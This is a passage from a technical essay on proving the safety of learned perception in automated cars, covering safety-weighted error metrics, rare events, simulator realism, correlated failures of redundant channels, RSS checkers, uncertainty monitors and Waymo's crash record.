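### Harmless and dangerous errors

Developers usually compare detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP). At many score thresholds, they measure the detector's *recall* (the share of real objects it finds) and *precision* (the share of its reports that are correct). A report is correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by enough, often half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

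This score is good for comparing detectors but treats all objects of a class alike. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They propose measuring errors by the braking involved. For a missed stationary object, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the object and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h that detects a stopped vehicle at 40 metres has to brake at 2.7 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. If it first detects the vehicle at 20 metres, it needs 6.1, which is close to an emergency stop. For false objects, they multiply the average braking by how long the error lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason.

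They compared three systems on the cars in nuScenes:

| System | Cars missed | Misses that call for hard braking | False cars | Total needless loss of speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint detects more nonexistent cars than AB3DMOT, but they disappear sooner and so would cause less needless braking. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, is by far the best at avoiding these false detections but the worst at avoiding missed cars. Across all the tests, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error.

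The method's collision check ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding errors worth examining, not for certification.

Giving dangerous errors more weight in training need not make a detector worse in other respects. Overestimating the distance to a truck, for example, is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that extra training that emphasised such overestimates improved both the safety-weighted score and the standard one. But a weighted score is still an average over a dataset, so it can't reveal errors in situations the dataset lacks.

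### Why triggering conditions are hard to list

The search for triggering conditions under clause 7 works well when the conditions can be named. For the car that passes parked vehicles too fast, Nolte and colleagues can name the condition, a pedestrian in an occluded area, because it follows from a gap in the specification. A trained network's errors need not fit human categories such as "fog" or "glare". They may depend on a combination of a pedestrian's coat, the background and the camera angle that nobody has a word for.

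Tests can mislead even when there are only a few known factors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW validated its first level 3 system, gives a hypothetical example in which a team studies how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The team tests four factors: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. It changes one factor at a time in 100 experiments and concludes that the angle probably doesn't matter. It then tries all 16 combinations of high and low values in 96 experiments and finds that the angle matters a lot.

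The data came from a formula, so the reason is known. The angle strongly affects the result at high speed but has no effect at low speed. The team missed this at first because it had kept the speed low whenever it changed the angle.

No team could test every combination of many factors, so the framework relies on the statistical principle that a few factors and simple combinations of them usually account for most of the effect. This seems reasonable for the range of a lidar but is harder to defend for a camera network that takes a million pixels as input. Engineers also cannot vary a factor in an experiment if they have left it off the list.

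A list of a network's known weaknesses can also go out of date with the next training run. Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT-Drive*, inserted rare objects into driving scenes and asked a model to choose a suitable combination of speed and steering for each of 3,536 test scenes. A general-purpose model trained on images and text chose acceptably in 50.3% of them. After ordinary further training on driving data, the figure fell to 32.4%. A list of the model's weaknesses made before that training would have missed many of the new ones.

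Pavlitska et al. assess the risk from network limitations by combining the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with a similar method for cyberattacks. Their example of poor generalisation is a previously unseen object that causes the network to fail. They rate the impact as high, the likelihood as medium because such inputs are rare, and the overall risk as high. These ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements, so they can help a company decide what to work on first but can't provide a miss rate for a safety case. The safety goal they derive is reliable detection in "previously unseen driving scenarios". A company can test this only by sample, because a scenario is no longer unseen once it is in the test set.

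### Experiments with bad weather and rare objects

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors' mAP fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. Among object classes, buses had the largest drop and cars the smallest.

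The numbers overstate the effect of weather, because the test images came from a different dataset. Some of the drop may be due to different cameras and streets. The night images also contained only 57 buses, and a carmaker would include bad weather in its training data. Still, the experiment shows that a score from clear days is weak evidence of how a network will perform on a winter evening.

Researchers can isolate the effect of weather by testing a detector on the same images with and without artificial rain or fog. *MambaFusion* (2026), which benefits from combining cameras with lidar, lost only 8.55% of its mAP on a benchmark with 20 kinds of artificial disturbance, including weather, sensor noise and motion blur. But artificial rain may lack the features of real rain that confuse a detector, so the small loss is weaker evidence of good performance in real weather than it seems.

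Patel and Jung tested a detector on recordings made in real rain and found that a standard score can fail to reflect a rise in errors. The detector discarded detections with high uncertainty. They set the cut-off in clear weather so that, on average, no more than 10% of the remaining detections in a frame would be wrong. In one comparison, the share of wrong detections was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, yet the usual measure of how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The rainy frames came from only 24 recordings, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. For a stricter limit of 1%, the cut-offs that still met it after a change of conditions did so by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections.

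Networks can also fail on rare objects. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) found that SAM3, a recent general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, failed on emergency vehicles with a distinctive regional appearance. These vehicles are common in their own regions but missing from the standard benchmarks.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models that plan a path directly from camera images. They inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 real scenes, exactly at a point the vehicle had actually reached half a second to two seconds later. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan came from the object.

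The models reacted weakly to pedestrians. For four of them, the presence of a pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points. Even in the best result, 62% of plans were unsafe. Excluding cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision made little difference.

Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan. They often mentioned the pedestrian but mostly failed to act on it, so poor detection was not the main reason for the failures. In one of the datasets, the same two models described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the training data had led the models to treat cars in front as moving. If so, a stationary car is a triggering condition that a list of weather and lighting conditions would not include.

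These are research models, and the test scored a single four-second plan, while a real car would make a new plan several times a second. But most of the models are among the best on ordinary driving benchmarks, and their scores on those benchmarks gave little indication of the problem.

### The heavy tail of rare events

Suppose a network cannot handle ten kinds of event, and each occurs once per 10,000 km. The car would meet one of them every 1,000 km on average. A test of 10 million km would include each kind about 1,000 times, so engineers would find all ten.

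Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds of problem, and each occurs once per 10 million km. The car still meets one every 1,000 km, but the same test would miss about 3,700 of the kinds. If the engineers fixed every kind they had found, the car would still meet an unsolved one about every 2,700 km. Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*, because very rare events together make up a large share of the total. If driving problems follow such a distribution, each additional kilometre of testing removes less risk than the one before.

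Benchmarks give little evidence of how heavy the tail of rare driving situations is. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) finds that most of them cover general situations and neglect rare, safety-critical ones.

To argue that its dataset is complete enough, a company can list the conditions in its ODD and show that it has enough images for each, but this reveals only the gaps that someone has thought of. It can also search its recordings automatically for rare events. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort clips into types such as road debris, animals, work zones and emergency vehicles. A rare object counts only if the car responded to it, for example by braking. This finds relevant clips efficiently, but people still define the types.

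A third argument uses the rate at which new kinds of event still appear. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of events seen. In the heavy-tailed example, the test would record about 10,000 events, and about 3,700 kinds would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 37%, which is correct.

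This estimate is one of the few ways to measure anything about scenarios that nobody has thought of, and companies could report it more often. Its weakness is that it depends on how engineers group events. If they put all animals in one category, the estimate soon falls to almost zero, even if the network recognises deer and fails on kangaroos.

### What simulation adds

In simulation, a company can test how its car responds to a child running into the road 10,000 times without endangering anyone. It can change one detail while keeping the rest the same, and repeat all the tests after each update. *Scenario-based testing* groups such tests into classes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and varies the speeds, distances and lighting within each. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how companies divide the vehicle's acceptance criterion into validation targets for each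 class, then test against those targets in simulation, on a track or on the road.

The company calculates a failure rate per kilometre by multiplying how often each class of scenario occurs by the share of those cases in which the car fails, then adding up the results. It can estimate the failure share in simulation, but it has to measure the frequency in real traffic.

The simulated cases must also have a realistic mix of speeds and distances. In BMW's framework, engineers learn this mix from customers' cars. In its illustrative example, they draw 1,000 cases from the mix and re-enact them on a test track with real sensors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that companies often have test cases that do not match the modelled conditions of use. Engineers can't simply put the share of failures from such cases into the sum.

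Simulators differ in what they give the software:

| Kind of simulation | What the software receives | Main limitation for testing a network |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level | A list of objects and their positions | Leaves out the perception network |
| Computer-generated world | Images drawn from 3D models | Images differ from those of a real camera |
| Reconstructed scene | New views computed from real recordings | The whole image is artificial, even the unchanged parts |
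| Edited recording | Real images with an object added | Recorded traffic cannot react to the car |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to generate unusual situations for a simulator and records a triggering condition whenever the driving system breaks a safety rule, as evidence for clause 7. It describes the surroundings with simplified coordinates rather than detailed images, so it is better suited to finding a dangerous manoeuvre than a coat that a camera network fails to detect.

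### How to tell whether a simulator is realistic

The new UN rules require evidence that a simulator is credible. For the car's movements, this evidence is fairly easy to get. Engineers brake a real car on a wet track, simulate the same stop, and compare the stopping distances.

A simulated camera image that looks perfect to a person may still affect a network differently from a real one, so engineers have to compare the network's outputs. They can record a scene on a test track, build a copy in the simulator, and run the same detector on both. Suppose they do this for 1,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses 20 in the real images and 20 in the copies. If it misses the same 20 people in both, the simulator is a good guide to where the detector fails. If it misses only one person in both, the matching miss rates are close to a coincidence, and the simulator can't show which scenes are dangerous.

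Such a comparison supports the simulator only for scenes like those compared. A company most needs simulation for events too rare or dangerous to record, and for these it has few real images to compare. It therefore has to argue that a simulator that is accurate for ordinary pedestrians is also accurate for someone carrying a mattress in the rain.

A network may fail a simulated test because the graphics are unfamiliar, or pass because the simulator leaves out a reflection that would have confused it. Theodoridis and colleagues did not use CARLA, a popular driving simulator, because they expected a large gap between synthetic and real images for models trained on real ones. In their edited scenes, an ordinary detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects in the front camera's images. The objects were therefore recognisable, but this doesn't prove that a driving model would react to a real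 pedestrian in the same way.

### The case that more data will close the gap

Many of these failures come from networks that nobody had prepared for the test. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one of their six models, ReCogDrive, further on edited scenes. It then braked much harder for hazards, including unfamiliar types of object and hazards in entirely real scenes, and drove almost as well as before in ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that training on partly synthetic images can carry over to the road. It also suggests that large pretrained models already recognise many rare hazards and need only a little training to act on them.

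Similarly, when Tang and colleagues used a training method that preserves what the model has already learned, its score on rare objects rose to 60.8% instead of falling.

A company with a large fleet can routinely find a failure in its recordings, generate thousands of variations, retrain the network, and rerun every earlier scenario overnight. If retraining on one rare event also helps the network handle similar ones, the company doesn't have to foresee every rare event. *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates multi-camera recordings of rare events for retraining and tests the retrained models in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next.

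This is a convincing argument that networks will keep improving, but it is weaker evidence of how safe a given network is now. A score of 60.8% means the model chose badly in about four in ten scenes with rare objects. *OpenLongTail* measures progress in simulation, so its results also depend on how realistic the simulator is. Each retrained network still needs its own measurement.

Companies can make the problem smaller by restricting where the system drives. BMW's level 3 system, which has regulatory approval, works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Because pedestrians are rare there and there are no junctions, far fewer kinds of event can occur, and engineers can re-enact many of them on a track. A driverless taxi in a city centre must handle pedestrians and junctions all day.

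## Can the rest of the car make up for the network's errors?

A company that cannot prove its camera network free of dangerous errors can try to stop those errors from hurting anyone. A second sensor may detect the pedestrian the camera missed, a simple program may block a bad manoeuvre, and the car may slow down or stop when conditions get too difficult. An annex to the 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on redundancy, unfamiliar data and uncertainty estimates, but sets no requirements. All of these measures can reduce risk, but how much depends on how often they fail at the same time as the network.

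### What a second channel is worth

A *channel* is a chain of sensors and software that can detect a danger by itself. Suppose a car has two channels, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as spray from a lorry. These *common-cause failures* alone put the car in danger about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as if the channels failed independently. Halving all the other failures would barely change the total rate.

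Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability *p*, both fail together with a probability of about

ρ*p* + *p*²

where ρ is the correlation between the failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. A correlation of 0.1 gives the one in 100,000 above. Even 0.01, which would count as negligible in most fields, gives one in a million.

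Testing redundant channels can take as long as testing the whole system, although redundancy is attractive partly because it seems to shorten testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a whole system fails at most once in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure. Showing that one channel fails at most once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without a failure, but the company also has to show that when the first channel fails, the second fails in at most one of 10,000 cases. That takes 30,000 failures of the first channel, and collecting them at a rate of one per 10,000 hours takes 300 million hours.

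Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by calculating how many observations it takes to show that a correlation is low enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, had already argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability. A company can be fairly sure that two channels make the car safer, but to multiply their failure rates it needs a reason from the design why they should fail independently.

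### Why separately built systems fail together

Having separate teams build the channels is not a good enough reason to assume that the channels fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

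Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million further tests. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

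In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Their 48 programs failed together on 429 tests, where 115 were expected. They traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, a common cause that separate programming cannot remove.

Redundancy is still worthwhile when programs don't fail independently. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged less than one failure per trio, so assuming independence can greatly overstate the benefit.

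Shared training data are an obvious common cause of errors in neural networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or tiny photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate ones. Using a different architecture or different starting weights barely changed the correlation. A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

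These networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of their test images, so their correlations cannot simply be applied to a car's detector, whose dangerous errors should be far rarer. But even a correlation of 0.01 would be too high for the calculation above, and the lowest correlation here is more than fifty times that. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports that similar algorithms and similar inputs lead to similar errors. Two pedestrian detectors from different suppliers may both have been trained on images in which nobody carries a mattress, and so could both miss a pedestrian who is carrying one.

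### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Physics gives a better reason to expect separate failures. Radar works well in bad weather, when cameras have trouble, but metal objects that have little effect on cameras can confuse it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses such differences to make its case for testing sensors. All three work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems.

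They propose three subsystems based on different technologies, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and reports a false danger with probability at most *p*, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

6*cp*²

Here *c* measures how far the subsystems are from independence. It is 1 if they are independent, and 1,000 in the example with the lorry's spray. For a target of one error in a billion hours, each subsystem may make an error about once every 77,000 hours if *c* = 1, so they say that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough, whereas testing the complete system would take a billion. If *c* = 1,000, each subsystem may make an error only once in about 2.4 million hours.

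They argue that *c* should be small even for cameras and lidar, which both suffer in fog. The camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar tends to report false ones because its beams reflect off particles in the air. This argument is plausible for fog, but it doesn't cover causes that nobody has thought of, and they don't measure *c*. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, using sensors that work on different principles can often minimise the factors they share but cannot entirely remove them.

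Some shared causes are unrelated to weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes calibration faults, in which the car has a wrong record of where a sensor points. The sensor seems to work normally, but the car puts the objects it detects in the wrong place. Software can also freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. These faults fall partly under ISO 26262, but they defeat the redundancy that a SOTIF argument relies on.

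The car's ability to make up for the network's errors also depends on how it combines its sensors. Usually one program, often a network, merges all the data into a single picture of the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects that this gives redundancy without independence, and proposes two separate channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely. The merged picture may well be more accurate in typical conditions, since a faint shape in the image and a faint echo can together reveal a pedestrian, but it leaves the company with only one channel on which to base its safety case.

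Two separate channels will sometimes disagree, so the company needs a rule for when the car brakes. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes falsely up to twice as often. If both must agree, it brakes falsely less often but misses up to twice as many pedestrians. Adding sensors therefore doesn't automatically make a car safer. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

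### A simple checker for a complex planner

A second channel can be a *checker*, a program that examines the planner's proposed path and brakes if the path is dangerous. It does not have to be able to drive. Checking a path is much easier than finding a good one, so the checker can be small enough for engineers to review line by line.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a checker that can run on a cheap microcontroller. It receives the planned path and raw scans from a single lidar, and it checks a limited region around the path at each scan to determine whether the car must stop. Because it has its own sensor and rules, it can still call for a stop when a camera network misses a pedestrian.

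A checker also needs a definition of "dangerous". The best-known one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. For a car that follows another, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. In this formula ρ is a response time, not a correlation. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*₁ and *v*₂. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during the response time and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

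For two cars at 100 km/h, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 35 metres. If the gap gets any smaller, the rear car must brake as described. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS rules for cars driving in the same lane.

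The proof's guarantee holds only if the assumption about *B* is right. The gap has to be 45 metres if the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared, and 83 metres if *B* is unlimited, in which case the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Traffic would not flow like that, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values. This is a strength of RSS, because it turns a judgement about acceptable risk, otherwise hidden in millions of weights, into a handful of numbers that people can argue about.

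RSS is designed to keep the car from *causing* accidents, which is a different goal from the absence of unreasonable risk. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. RSS lets the car pass at normal speed, assuming she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and is killed, the car is not responsible under RSS, but her death would still count toward an acceptance criterion stated in deaths per hour. A company that proves its planner follows RSS therefore still has to show separately that the car meets the criterion.

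### Checkers with the same blind spots

The formula for the safe gap takes distances and speeds as given. Suppose the safe gap is 35 metres and a lorry is 30 metres ahead. If the perception software reports 40 metres, the checker does nothing. If the software reports no lorry at all, there is no gap to calculate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a "safety-critic miss" and acknowledge that sensing mistakes can cause accidents despite their proof.

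The same weakness appears in an automated parking system that *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses as a case study. In addition to its normal path-following software, the car has an emergency brake that activates when the learned object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake protects a pedestrian whom the path-following software would have hit, but only if the detector has found the pedestrian. It is therefore not a second line of defence against the detector's own errors, although it would look like one in a safety case.

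The lidar checker avoids this because it uses raw scans, but a cloud of lidar points can be a child, a plastic bag or exhaust fumes. A checker that brakes for all of them will brake falsely too often; the limit in the earlier example was one false braking per 3 million km. To tell a bag from a child, engineers may end up adding a learned classifier, which gives the checker the problem it was supposed to solve. False braking is less serious for a slow shuttle, whose passengers can put up with some unnecessary stops, than for a car on a motorway.

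Some researchers use a learned monitor and look for its weaknesses. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train a monitor to predict collisions from a driving system's internal signals. They then search in simulation for scenarios the monitor gets wrong and retrain it on them. This should improve the monitor, but a company that relied on it would still need evidence about its remaining errors, just as it does for the detector.

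### Can the car tell when it does not know?

Another approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty, so that the car can drive more carefully when uncertainty is high. Engineers can *calibrate* a detector's scores so that, in the test data, 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are real objects. They can also run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

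To detect unfamiliar inputs, engineers often record the numbers that one of the network's later layers produces for the training images. On the road, the car measures how far each new image's numbers are from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance passes a threshold.

These methods work least well in the conditions where they are most needed. In one of Patel and Jung's lidar comparisons, the same cut-off let through nearly twice the share of wrong detections in rain as in clear weather. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data.

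Gottschalk and colleagues found a related problem when they sorted the test images by how uncertain each of their pairs of networks was. Among the most uncertain eighth of the images, the correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.23 to 0.45. Among the most certain eighth, it was 0.99 or higher. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Neither a low score nor a disagreement would have revealed these errors. Some of them may be mislabelled images, but the pattern suggests that uncertainty may not expose common-cause failures.

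False alarms limit what the car can do with a warning. Suppose a car passes 1,000 scenes an hour, and one scene in a million is dangerously unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 95% of these scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others would score very well on a benchmark. In 1,000 hours, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and probably catch the one dangerous scene expected in that time. No passenger would accept a car that stopped for ten false alarms an hour, so the company would have to raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor would then miss more of the unfamiliar scenes.

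Monitors also have limits that no better algorithm can remove. If familiar and unfamiliar scenes can produce the same inputs, no rule can tell those inputs apart. The false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least the overlap between the probability distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With an overlap of 20%, a monitor that raises false alarms in 1% of familiar scenes must miss at least 19% of unfamiliar ones. In an extreme case, a pedestrian in a grey coat in front of a grey wall may look to the camera like an ordinary wall.

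Even without any overlap, the monitor has to learn where familiar scenes end without examples of everything beyond them. The company can add unusual scenes to the training data, but only of kinds it has thought of or happened to record. A guarantee for every kind of unfamiliar scene would require an assumption about how such scenes differ from familiar ones. A monitor can still catch many unfamiliar scenes, but the company also has to estimate its miss rate from a sample.

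### Restricting the car and stopping it

Some difficult conditions are easier to recognise than an unfamiliar scene. A car can measure light, rain and its own speed with simple instruments, and disable self-driving outside set limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define such limits for their parking system, measuring rain in centimetres per hour and fog by visibility in metres. The car then combines the measured conditions with evidence about the detector's data and tests into a confidence score that changes during the drive.

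They also refine the limits automatically from simulated drives. Someone has to check the results, because two of the published rules contradict each other on whether driving at 60 km/h without rain is within the permitted conditions for the same light and visibility.

Lower speed helps against errors of every kind, including those nobody has foreseen. The shuttle needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but little more than 5 metres from 20 km/h. A detector that finds pedestrians late may therefore be acceptable in a car park but dangerous on a main road. A speed limit is also easy to verify, unlike independence between channels.

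When a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe response. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), one monitor checks whether the system behaves correctly and another detects scenes unlike those in development and testing. If either finds a problem, the car can reduce its functions step by step, and it records data about the event. The car resumes full control only after a human safety operator confirms that the problem is over.

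Stopping is not always safe, because a car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. Even to pull over, the car must detect that the hard shoulder is free, perhaps with the same sensors that caused the alarm. The company therefore has to include the stop in its hazard analysis and show that the car can carry it out with whatever is still working.

Guan and colleagues add that a checker can hide a planner's weaknesses, because the car seems to drive well while the checker keeps intervening. They want researchers to report what triggers a checker, how often it intervenes, and how this affects the car's progress and comfort. Companies could usefully include the same information in a safety case. A rise in interventions after an update would be an early warning of a problem.

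### When one network does the driving

All the measures so far are easiest to apply when the car has separate parts. The detector passes a list of objects to the planner, and engineers can set a requirement, measure errors and compare sensors at this interface. With end-to-end driving, the company trains the whole system together. Some recent designs, called *vision-language-action models*, combine images, language and driving in one model and may explain their decisions in words.

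A detector trained separately from the planner can score well on objects that hardly matter to the car. A simple list of objects also leaves out details that the planner could have used, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. In end-to-end training, the final driving task determines which information the network learns to use. This approach also fits the view that safety should be judged by what the whole vehicle does.

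But the shuttle's safety case depended on a requirement that the detector report a pedestrian at least 23 metres away and miss at most one in a million. A network that outputs only a path does not report pedestrians, so engineers cannot test it against this requirement. When the car drives towards a pedestrian, they also cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop, or planned a bad manoeuvre, so they do not know what kind of training data to add. Guan and colleagues consider this difficulty in locating failures the strongest form of the complaint that such systems are black boxes.

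Many current designs add *auxiliary outputs* to the path, such as a map, a list of objects or a written explanation. UniAD trains detection, tracking, prediction and planning together, and EMMA outputs objects, road layout and its planned path as text. Engineers can then measure missed pedestrians again, which is very useful for finding errors.

An auxiliary output, such as a list of objects, is weaker safety evidence than it looks, because the car's path need not follow from it. Theodoridis and colleagues found models whose output mentioned a pedestrian but whose driving did not respond to it. A requirement on the list of objects restricts the car's behaviour only if the planner uses the list. Engineers can test this by adding a pedestrian to a recorded scene and checking that both the list and the path change, but each test covers only one scene.

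The other answer is a parallel safety channel, a separate layer that checks the path the learned network plans against rules such as RSS. Guan and colleagues consider where to put this layer an open question. If it acts only after the network has planned, it can stop some collisions but does not make the network drive any better. Including it in training lets the network learn from it but may make the layer harder to certify. They also note that most published work on end-to-end driving reports better test results rather than formal guarantees.

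A safety channel needs its own perception, so the requirements no longer placed on the main network apply to the safety channel instead. Using a second large model as the checker would be risky because it could make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing models from different families barely reduced the errors they shared. These results are for text rather than driving, but vision-language-action models are built on similar models.

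A conventional channel with its own lidar is the more convincing choice, but its reliability would still be hard to show. Suppose an end-to-end planner would cause a fatal collision once in 10,000 hours without this channel to check its plans, and the target is the EU's one in 10 million hours. The checker then has to stop 999 out of 1,000 of these collisions. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the checker on about 3,000 dangerous plans without a miss, and the planner would take 30 million hours to produce that many. The company could provoke such plans in simulation or take them from an older, worse planner, but it would then have to argue that the new planner fails in the same ways.

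## What do driverless fleets already on the road show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is the best evidence so far that a car which relies on learned components can drive safely. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

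| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

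The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts with the Poisson formula. They treat the human crash rates as exact, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for error from a badly chosen benchmark. Even the low end of each interval is a large improvement over the human rate.

Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 instead of 404. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

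The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has independently studied Waymo's record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

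The sample was too small to compare Waymo reliably with human drivers on some kinds of crash. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which gives a rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Waymo says its fleet has not driven enough miles to assess deaths, and it gives no separate result for them. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths over the whole distance and uses a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads.

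The IIHS data allow a rough calculation for city streets. Human drivers in the study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If they were in one or none, Waymo could already claim with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human one. With two, it could not quite make that claim, because a fleet at the human rate would have a 6% chance of having two or fewer.

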